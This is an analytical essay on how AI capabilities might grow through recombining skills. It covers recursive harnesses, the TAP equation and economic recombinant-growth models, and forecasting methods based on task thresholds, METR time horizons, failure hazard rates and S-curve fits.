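A harness mostly removes the limit on how much material a model can handle, if the work can be divided into parts. Its program can also carry a result, such as a sales figure, from one step to the next without a model having to find it again or copy it out. Giving each part a fresh context keeps its instructions and examples from interfering with other parts. A harness can also add a skill without training, by connecting a tool or specialist that already has it.

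Of the five conditions for unlimited coordination, recognising which skills a task needs shifts most clearly when a harness is used, from the model doing the work to the model dividing it. The dividing model may not be able to do this well. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the recursive harness improved Qwen3.8-27B's score by more than 15 points, but the weaker Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 alone on the eight hard benchmarks and only 15.3 in the harness. After Qwen3-30B learned to use the harness by training on artificial tasks, its average rose to 25.0.

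Errors also pass between copies. In the 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder scored 48% at labelling and counting with one level of calls, but 26% with two levels and 32% with three. It often made coding mistakes, and each additional copy that could write code could make more. Adding levels slightly improved GPT-5's score on the same test.

Some requirements also apply to the whole result, however the harness divides the work. Three agents can each write a good section of a market report, but the combined report can still be too long, use two different units and draw inconsistent conclusions. A program can count the words, but a model has to find the inconsistent conclusions, and it needs the relevant parts of all three sections in its context.

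Fresh contexts also discard the small lessons that Second Thoughts argues add up over a long project. A copy can pass on what it has learned only in its answer, so it has to judge what will matter to work it cannot see.

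## Mathematical models of growth by combination

When a recursive harness combines several skills to finish a task, it usually produces only an answer, so the next task starts from the same skills as before. Growth would be very different if each new combination became a skill that later tasks could reuse. A model that could write market reports might then use that skill to write business plans, and use business planning as part of a larger task. Biologists and economists have modelled this feedback for species, inventions and ideas. Depending on the assumptions, growth explodes, settles at a steady percentage rate or is linear.

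### The theory of the adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula that turns this idea, the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, into a count:

M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items that exist at step t. The first term is the number that remain after a share μ has died out or become obsolete. In the second term, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from the M that exist, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that become new items in one step. αᵢ usually shrinks as i grows, because many items are harder to combine than a few. The sum runs from pairs to the single combination of all M items.

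If every combination succeeds and nothing dies out, a stock of two items grows to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸. For AI skills, this would mean that a system could coordinate any number of skills at once and keep every result as a new skill. The formula also counts the same items again at every step. Without these duplicates, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is hardly more plausible.

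Lower weights produce a long wait before the explosion. When 1% of combinations succeed at each step, a stock of two takes 85 steps to pass ten billion, and it stays tiny for most of that time. Two items can form only one pair, so at the initial rate the first new item takes 100 steps. A third item raises the number of possible combinations from 1 to 4, a fourth to 11 and a fifth to 26. Each new item at least doubles the number, because every old combination can now be made with or without it. Each wait is therefore at most half as long as the one before, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the explosion should come within about twice the time the first new item takes. This gives 200 steps here, an overestimate because the first few items more than double the number of combinations.

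Making combinations harder to form delays the explosion without changing it. Suppose each additional item in a combination divides its chance of success by a. With two initial items, the explosion comes after 18 steps when a is 10, 144 when a is 100, and 1,392 when a is 1,000. A larger initial stock shortens the delay. With ten items, the explosion comes after 216 steps when a is 1,000.

Losses work differently because the balance between losses and additions is unstable. In the 1% example, the two cancel out at a loss rate of 0.5% per step. Above that rate the stock dies out, while at 0.49% it still explodes, but after 327 steps instead of 85. The closest equivalent in a language model is forgetting, in which later training damages a skill. According to the equation, forgetting would either stop growth or only delay it.

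### A cap on the size of combinations

The equation allows combinations of any size. To see how growth changes if only small ones work, suppose a combination of i items has a weight of 0.1ⁱ. The example includes i = 1 because some versions of the equation let single items produce new ones, as when an inventor improves a design without borrowing from another. Without a cap on combination size, the additions per step come to 1.1ᴹ − 1. The table compares this with the additions under three caps.

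| Stock | Additions with no cap | At most four items | At most two items | Single items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 50 | 116 | 60 | 17 | 5 |
| 100 | 13,780 | 613 | 60 | 10 |

With a stock of 10 items, the cap makes almost no difference. With 100, a system that can join any number of items adds 230 times as many new ones as a system that can join only pairs. The uncapped system's average new item joins about nine old ones, and about four-fifths of its additions combine seven or more. Skill-Mix, the test of combining language skills, stopped at six, so it doesn't cover most of the growth in the uncapped column.

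The next table starts each system with ten items, no losses and the same weights.

| Step | Single items only | At most two | At most four | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 19 | 31 | 55 | 67 |
| 8 | 21 | 39 | 138 | 666 |
| 9 | 24 | 50 | 2,127 | 4 × 10²⁷ |

After four steps, an observer could not distinguish a system with a cap of four from one with no cap. After nine steps, the capped system has about two thousand items, while the uncapped system has more than anyone could store.

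In these tables, an item made in one step cannot contribute to a combination until the next. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, let the length of a step shrink to zero, so that new items are available immediately. If only single items produce new ones, the stock grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dM/dt = aM, which gives M = M₀ · e^(at)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If only pairs produce new items, the number of pairs is roughly proportional to the square of the stock:

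dM/dt = bM², which gives M = 1 / (1/M₀ − bt)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(bM₀), when the stock becomes infinite. With b = 0.005 and ten items at the start, the stock takes 10 units of time to double, then 5, then 2.5, and becomes infinite at t = 20. In continuous time, a cap of two therefore does not prevent an explosion, and only a cap of one does. In the example that also includes single items, a cap of two delays the explosion from about 5 units of time to about 11.

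With fixed steps, by contrast, the stock stays finite at every date, although pairwise growth still becomes extremely fast because each step eventually adds an amount proportional to the square of the stock. Bellina and colleagues stress that real systems are finite and usually move in steps, so the infinite result comes from the continuous approximation. For AI, which version fits better depends on the time between learning a skill and being able to build on it. A developer who trains a new model every few months works in long steps, while a harness that saved each working program for immediate reuse would be closer to continuous time.

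One variant that Cortês and colleagues study also gives exponential growth from single items, although they do not study a version limited to pairs. In this "two-scale" variant, single items produce new ones at 1% per step, while each larger combination has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The stock grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps, reaches about 17 items and then explodes. A long record of steady exponential progress is therefore equally compatible with an explosion next year and with a cap of one, where only single items produce new ones.

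A formula of this kind can also fit the past well and still give a useless date for when growth becomes infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the pairwise curve to nearly two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. The date also depends heavily on where the data ends. Bellina and colleagues recount that the same method would have put infinite population 300 years away in Charlemagne's time and 30 years away in Napoleon's.

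### Whether the products become parts

Growth by combination can explode only if the products join the stock of things to combine. Bellina and colleagues show this by treating each US patent as a combination of codes, which the patent office assigns to label the technologies a patent uses. The number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes, and until about 1980 the number of codes grew linearly. Patents therefore grew exponentially over time but did not explode, because a new patent does not create a new code.

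A new composite task, like a new patent, can combine existing components without adding to them. A model that writes its first market report can do one more task, but its component skills are still search, arithmetic and prose. If developers add component skills at a constant rate and any set of them works, the number of usable sets grows exponentially. If only single skills and pairs work, it grows with the square of the number of skills. Neither case includes the feedback that makes the TAP equation explode.

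Counting the report as a new skill does not by itself supply that feedback, because under the AND rule two five-skill tasks in sequence are exactly as likely to succeed as one task that uses the same ten skills directly. The composite becomes a useful part only if it is more reliable than the chain of skills inside it, which usually takes practice. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice, but the attempts and the checking cost money.

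### When testing is the bottleneck

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents an economic model and compares research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. The number of possible crosses soon exceeds what the station can grow and assess. Weitzman concludes that the main limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not the supply of possible ideas.

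Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set the model out in continuous time. Let H be the number of new combinations, R the research budget and π the chance that a combination becomes useful. This chance is zero without spending and rises with the amount spent per combination, R/H, though with diminishing returns:

new useful ideas = H · π(R/H)

Suppose that π(x) = x/(1 + x) and the budget is 100.

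| Combinations available | New useful ideas, budget 100 | New useful ideas, budget 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 |

Doubling the budget hardly helps when there are only ten combinations, because the researchers have run out of things to try. It doubles the result when there are a million, whereas going from a thousand combinations to a million adds only 10% to the first column. Once combinations are plentiful, the number of useful ideas is close to π′(0) · R, which does not depend on H. Here π′(0) is the yield per unit of the first small amount spent on each combination.

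Growth then depends on where the research budget comes from. In Weitzman's model, useful ideas raise output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research, so the economy settles into exponential growth. Tsur and Zemel instead treat research spending as a choice, and find that growth may stop despite an endless supply of combinations. It continues only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future and the economy starts with enough capital.

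In AI, a trial is an attempt at a composite task followed by a check of the result. On Weitzman's account, the range of reliable tasks should grow fastest in fields where checking takes few resources, such as mathematics and programming. Doubling the resources for trials should also roughly double the number of new tasks, however many combinations remain untried. Better AI could reduce the resources each trial needs, which would speed up growth for as long as that amount kept falling.

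The model may be too pessimistic because it divides the budget evenly among good and bad combinations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never occurred to an inventor, and chess grandmasters consider only a few of the possible moves. A language model may similarly ignore most pointless combinations because it learned from text by people who had already ignored them. This would raise the yield of each trial, but it would bring back explosive growth only if rejecting a bad combination used none of the budget.

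### The best of a great many combinations

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) considers the quality of combinations as well as their number. Jones recalls a seminar in which the economist Paul Romer talked about the huge number of possible combinations, and his colleague George Akerlof asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. In Jones's model, ideas are recipes made from n ingredients, and each recipe has a random value. The economy tries all of them and uses the best.

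The result depends on how rare very good recipes are. Suppose that values have an exponential tail, so the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is e^(−θx). Each further increase of the same size is then rarer by the same factor. After K recipes, the best value Z lies roughly where one recipe would be expected to exceed it:

K · e^(−θZ) ≈ 1, so Z ≈ ln K / θ

If each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, n ingredients give K = 2ⁿ possible recipes, and the best value Z is about 0.69n/θ. Z grows linearly with n because it depends on the logarithm of K. Going from 10 to 20 ingredients raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles the best value.

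Jones still gets exponential economic growth because, in his model, a growing population of researchers makes the number of ingredients grow exponentially. He does not limit how many ingredients a recipe can have. The next table limits recipes to two ingredients and gives values as multiples of the average recipe's value.

| Ingredients | Best of all combinations | Best single ingredient or pair |
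|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 69 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 13.1 |

With the cap, multiplying the number of ingredients by ten raises the best value by only about 4.6, regardless of the starting number. Exponential growth in ingredients would then produce only linear growth in value. The cap therefore removes exponential growth from Jones's model, whereas in the continuous TAP equation it only delays the explosion.

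Other tails give different curves. When values follow a normal distribution, the best value grows with the square root of n. With a Pareto tail, where the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−β), the best value grows as 2^(n/β), so for β = 2 it doubles with every two ingredients. Jones looks for evidence of the tail's shape in patents. A constant flow of new records can sustain growth under a Pareto tail because each record is a large improvement, but under a thin tail such as the exponential, improvements are small and their number has to rise. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. The rise favours a thin tail, although Jones accepts that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents.

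For task generality, the number of useful combinations matters more than the value of the best one, and Jones's logarithm does not apply to that number. If one recipe in a thousand is good enough, the number of good recipes still doubles with each added ingredient, from about one with 10 ingredients to about a thousand with 20 and a million with 30. A system could therefore become much more general even if its best new use were only slightly more valuable than the last.

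That count is too high, however, because it treats every recipe as an independent draw. A market report that also needs percentages is nearly the same task as one that does not, so many of the million recipes would be variations on a few ideas. Jones leaves correlated values to future work, but expects his result for the best recipe to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes become less alike.

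### Finding the numbers for AI skills

Each quantity in these models has a counterpart in AI, but the available measurements cover only some of them.

| Quantity in the models | Counterpart in AI | What tests can show so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Number of component skills | Exact in artificial tasks, dependent on the tester's list elsewhere |
| Losses | Skills that later training damages | Cases of forgetting, but no general rate |
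| Weight for size i | Share of sets of i skills that yield a new, useful task | Success rates for small sets |
| Cap | Largest set that works reliably | From a few instructions to thousands of keywords, depending on the task |
| Cost of a trial | Computation for an attempt, plus the check | Computation is easy to record, human checking less so |
| Tail of usefulness | How much value varies between combinations | Success scores do not measure value |

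The weights in the TAP equation have to reflect whether a task is useful as well as whether the model can do it, and usefulness probably reduces them more. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to nest string functions, its accuracy fell by about half or more with each added function, so a weight of 0.4ⁱ would be a fair summary of its success rates. With that weight and a stock of 100 skills, the uncapped TAP equation would add 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, new tasks in a single step, and few of those would be tasks that anyone wants.

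A researcher could estimate usefulness without running a model by drawing random sets of two, three, four or more skills from a fixed list and asking people in various occupations whether any task worth doing needs all of them. For each set size, the share of sets with such a task, multiplied by the model's success rate on those tasks, would give a rough weight. If people also put a price on each task, the survey would show the tail of the price distribution. The expected gap between the two highest prices stays the same as the sample grows if the tail is exponential, but widens if it is Pareto.

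Recombination can be measured in pharmaceutical research because the parts have clear boundaries. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical units that govern how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined groups that earlier drugs had already used, and 13% introduced a new group. Recombination also became more common over time. But drugs with a new group that entered clinical trials received more citations from later patents and a larger stock market response, so a count of drugs understates the contribution of new parts.

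Teng also fitted an economic model to this data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% at first and eventually to zero, because new groups become harder to find. These figures apply to one class of drugs, and similar figures for AI would depend on the tester's list of skills.

### The TAP equation applied to language models

*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) applies Kauffman's theory directly to AI. It extends the TAP equation with constraints from a model's design, training and context. It also reports experiments with three language models in which capabilities emerged in sudden transitions.

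Much of the motivation comes from an analogy with biology. Marín compares a model choosing its next word to a cell in a developing organism, whose history limits what it can become. The comparison fits the writing of a single text, since each word rules out some continuations and makes others likely, but it fits the growth of skills less well. The TAP equation describes a stock in which new items are kept, whereas a model's vocabulary and trained parameters don't change while it writes. Lasting new skills come from training, where the analogy with word choice no longer applies.

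Marín also claims to prove that language models are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, one very long run visits the possible states in the same proportions as a large number of separate runs. Marín argues that language models are not ergodic because an early word can change the probability of everything after it. But this dependence on the past does not by itself make a system non-ergodic. A model with a limited context window that keeps generating text and always gives every word a nonzero probability can eventually get from any context to any other. A finite system with that property is ergodic, however long the averages take to settle. In practice, models stop at the end of an answer and common settings exclude unlikely words, so a particular system may still be non-ergodic, but because of those settings rather than history dependence in general.

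Sudden transitions are weak support for the TAP equation because the quanta model and Okawa and colleagues' formula, which lack its feedback, also predict them. In the quanta model, the time between new skills gets longer because each remaining skill is rarer than the last, while in the TAP equation it gets shorter as the stock of skills grows. A researcher could test which pattern holds by fixing a list of skills before training starts and recording how much training separates each new skill from the one before.

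## Forecasting the range of tasks

Forecasting with the TAP equation or Jones's recipes requires a count of AI skills and an estimate of how many combinations are useful, and nobody has either. Most forecasters therefore work without a list of skills. Some rank all tasks by difficulty and ask how far up the ranking AI will get. Others estimate how often a system fails at each step of a task, or fit a curve to past progress. All of these methods depend on assumptions about how AI systems acquire and recombine skills, though forecasters rarely state them.

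### Tasks in order of difficulty

In a threshold model, every task falls on one scale of difficulty, and at any given time AI can do all the tasks below a certain level and none above it. As that level rises, so does the share of tasks AI can do.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define an automation index, I, as the highest level of task difficulty that AI can handle. The share of tasks at or below that level is Φ(I). They prefer to measure difficulty by how much computation a machine needs, which makes adding up a spreadsheet easy and walking over uneven ground hard. If the index grows exponentially, it will eventually pass the hardest task, if there is one, and AI can then do everything. Some tasks will always remain if difficulty has no upper limit. The dates in their scenarios are assumptions, because they chose distributions of task difficulty that lead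 to full automation in 5 or 20 years, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2023.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, ties the threshold to effective compute:

automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

Here C is effective compute, T is the amount that would automate every task, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation begins to spread and T. If f₀ is 10% and Δ is 6, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks when C is a thousandth of T. Epoch AI chose this straight line for simplicity and lets users change the values.

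Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the threshold from test results. He uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, L, and none that is longer. He also assumes that the hours people spend on longer and longer tasks follow a Pareto tail. The share of work that only people can do is then

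1 − α = F₀ · (L/L₀)^(−b)

where α is the automated share and F₀ is the share of work in tasks longer than some starting length L₀. Each time the horizon doubles, the human-only share shrinks by the same factor, 2^(−b). Tadepalli's main estimate of b is 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87. The table shows how much of the human-only work would remain.

| Doublings of the time horizon | b = 0.52 | b = 1.31 | b = 1.87 |
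|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 27% |
| 3 | 34% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 16% | 1% | 0.2% |

If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the main estimate implies that 92% of the remaining human-only research would disappear in a year. This is probably too fast. Tadepalli estimated b from 96 tasks in METR's test suite. The suite was built to test models, so its task lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. Most of its tasks take minutes or hours, so it can't show how much research consists of projects that take months.

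Threshold models do not distinguish between acquiring new capabilities and recombining existing ones. In these models, the heat pump report has a single difficulty level and becomes possible when the index reaches it, whether the system learned arithmetic or learned to combine arithmetic with search. The models also assume something like Epoch AI's "deep" world, since an increase in one quantity makes unrelated tasks possible together.

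Korinek and Suh come closest to describing recombination. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks that never change, and treat a new kind of job as a new combination of them. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before language models existed. In this account, AI can do a new job as soon as it can do the job's hardest atomistic task.

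That amounts to unlimited coordination, unless coordination is itself one of the atomistic tasks. Korinek and Suh do include planning and keeping track of the plan among the tasks involved in teaching economics. But a task on their scale has a fixed difficulty, whereas in the Skill-Mix and nested-function experiments, coordination became harder as the number of skills grew.

### A chance of failure at every step

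The subtask model starts from the AND rule. If a task has n subtasks and the system fails each one with probability h, it completes the task with probability (1 − h)^n. It succeeds half the time when

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.69/h

A system that fails 2% of subtasks reaches this point at 34 subtasks, and one that fails 0.2% reaches it at 346. Raising reliability on each subtask from 98% to 99.8% therefore lets the system do tasks about ten times as long. The model doesn't include any extra difficulty in joining subtasks unless a tester counts each handover as a separate subtask.

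In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would therefore have only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

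The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. This is about a third of the half-life for 80% reliability, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. If half-lives double every seven months, agents will succeed at tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first succeed half of the time. A forecast that is correct for a user who needs 50% reliability can therefore be years too early for one who needs 99%.

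METR's results roughly fit Ord's formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger gap than the formula gives.

Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seem to do better on long tasks. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their errors, but Ord points out that a group containing strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern even if each person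 had a constant failure rate.

### Two agents with the same score

The formula does not specify what h means. It could be the chance that an agent makes a mistake on a subtask it knows how to do, or the share of subtask types the agent has never learned. In the second case, the agent will fail at any task that includes one of those types.

Suppose two agents attempt tasks with 50 subtasks each, and both complete 36% of the tasks (0.98^50). Agent A has never learned 2% of the types of subtask and does all the others perfectly. Agent B can do every type but fails 2% of the time, at random. Testing each agent once per task would show no difference between them. The table shows what happens if the agents get several independent tries and a reliable checker picks out any correct result.

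| Tries at each task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 5 | 36% | 90% |
| 10 | 36% | 99% |

Agent B does not need any new skills. A harness that could check each subtask and repeat the failures would help while using even fewer resources. With one retry per subtask, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and the agent would complete 98% of tasks while running about one extra subtask per task. Neither method would help Agent A, which needs training on the missing subtasks, or a tool or another agent that can do them.

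When an agent lacks a capability that a task requires, it must acquire that capability through training. A forecaster who assumes the agent only needs to recombine capabilities it already has will wrongly expect better harnesses and more computation to widen its range of tasks. The opposite mistake is to wait for more training when the agent already has the capabilities it needs.

If real agents resemble A, the quanta model could explain why time horizons grow exponentially. In that model, the share of examples that need an unlearned skill falls as a power of the amount of data. If developers increase relevant data by the same factor each year, the share of missing subtasks halves at regular intervals, and each halving doubles the length of task an agent can do. With the exponent used earlier (a = 0.5), one halving takes eight times the data. On this account, slower growth in relevant data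 would slow the growth of time horizons.

### What repeated runs show

METR ran many of its tasks several times with the same model, so its data contains some evidence about which agent real models resemble. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of these sets of runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. So models tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly, as agent A does and as GPT-5.2 did in Vasileva's tests.

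Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Merlet Echavarría, gives a more precise comparison. It measures how many times shorter tasks must be for a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts, rather than in a single attempt. This factor is 1 for agent A, which either always succeeds at a task or never does. It is 4 for agent B, because doing one task four times is as hard as doing a task four times as long. The average across models was 2.3 in METR's earlier data and 2.4 in its later data.

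Real models therefore lie between the two agents. If every failure were either a random slip or a missing subtask, both at constant rates, these figures would imply that about 45% of failures were slips and 55% were missing subtasks. Ten tries would then raise the success rate on the 50-subtask tasks from 36% to 58%. This calculation is rough. Runs that METR launched together may have failed from the same technical fault or produced nearly identical text, and either would make missing subtasks look more common than they are.

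The constant failure rate has also come into doubt. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his original hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/t₅₀)^κ)

Here t is the task's length and t₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as a task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows the difference a κ of 0.75 makes.

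| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 88% |
| One quarter | 84% | 78% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 31% |
| Four times | 6% | 14% |

On this curve, the 80% horizon is 1/4.5 of the 50% horizon, within the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. The 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70, which is worse for uses that need high reliability.

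Zhao proves that the curve of success rate against task length cannot by itself show that agents make fewer mistakes as a task goes on. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 25%. The overall failure rate seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task.

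Repeated runs help here too. In this example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is 41%, the same as the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. Zhao shows that these chances are equal whenever the failure rate stays constant during each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, however much tasks differ in difficulty. If the failure rate fell during a task, succeeding twice would be less likely than succeeding once at a task twice as long.

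Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate within tasks for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the earlier data, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In the later data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Success twice in a row was more common than a constant rate would predict, which could mean that the later parts of tasks are harder or that human time is a loose measure of difficulty for AI. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

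If tasks of the same length vary this much, a time horizon is a poor threshold. The agent in the example has a 50% horizon of one hour, but it completes 66% of the easy four-hour tasks and only 10% of the hard one-hour tasks. Tadepalli would count all the four-hour tasks as human-only and all the tasks just under an hour as automated.

### How fast the measures are rising

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It gave a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

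METR's time-horizon measure is now close to its limit. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March, it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. These results are therefore too imprecise to show whether growth has sped up or slowed since the spring.

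Time horizons also measure the length of tasks more than their variety. The tasks come mostly from software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord notes that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and resource limits are loose. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that agents still struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. Much office work is like that. The market report, for example, has no pass-or-fail test.

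Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows steadier growth. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in time horizons can describe the same progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled about six times, from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or about four points per doubling. At this rate, 14 points a year would correspond to 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 104 days, which is close to METR's recent figures. Two models are too few to establish a conversion rate, however. Neither trend measures how many tasks a system can do, and a model could gain 14 points by improving at tasks it could already attempt.

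### Two S-curves that look exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the time-horizon data is as compatible with an approaching slowdown as with continued exponential growth. They divide a model's ability into two factors:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the contribution of pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. "Reasoning" is the contribution of training the model to work through problems step by step, and is zero for models without such training. Each factor follows an S-curve over time, and the researchers fitted the constants γ₁ and γ₂ to the data.

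An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, and so does a product of S-curves. Suppose three technologies each double an AI system's ability every year in their early phase, so that together they multiply it by eight. The yearly factor drops to four when one levels off, to two when the next does, and finally to one. If a new technology arrives each time an old one levels off, the overall trend can stay exponential indefinitely. Ge and colleagues conclude that anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting further breakthroughs.

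Their theory does not easily explain why time horizons have grown faster since 2023. They prove their result for technologies that all start growing at the same time, and in that case the growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can produce faster growth because its reasoning factor is zero until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

In the fit, November 2024 was the inflection point for base ability, where its S-curve began to flatten. Reasoning was projected to reach its own inflection point in June 2026. The researchers also fitted a single S-curve, with an inflection point in June 2025. The table shows the average squared error of three of the curves.

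| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, each an S-curve | 204 |
| Single S-curve | 27 |

These errors are weak evidence for a slowdown. They come from the same 15 models the researchers used to fit the curves, and the S-curves have more adjustable parameters than the exponential, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their error measure also favours the curve that best fits the newest models. Missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting five minutes for a one-minute horizon adds only 16. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives both ends of the record equal weight.

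Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 214 minutes, so the curve should level off at about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours.

The two-factor version is harder to reject. It puts its reasoning factor at half its maximum in June 2026, so that factor can at most double afterwards, and base ability should have little growth left. A time horizon several times longer than those of mid-2026 would contradict it, but METR's current tasks cannot measure one that long. The June 2026 date was also a projection from data that ended in November 2025, and it was never well determined, because S-curves with very different ceilings look much the same before they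 start to bend. Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Base ability roughly corresponds to acquisition, and reasoning partly to recombination, since writing out steps helps a model carry a result from one skill to another. On this reading, better recombination could hide a slowdown in acquisition for a while, but the range of tasks would stop growing once a model had used most of the useful combinations of what it knew. The correspondence is loose, because the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models can also teach a model to coordinate in ways it could not before, and the formula does not separate new skills from new uses of old ones.

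### Skills that current systems lack

All three kinds of model are fitted to past results. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts this approach for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but thinks it fails badly for tasks that AI cannot do at all. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could specify rules for every situation. In 2016, Andrew Ng published a table of important AI abilities that left out answering questions, programming and mathematics.

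Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks to be exposed to language models and 23% of those to be worth automating, which gives 4.6% of all tasks, and then applied a modest saving to each. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time. The estimate leaves out acquisition, because the list of exposed tasks stays the same for the whole decade.

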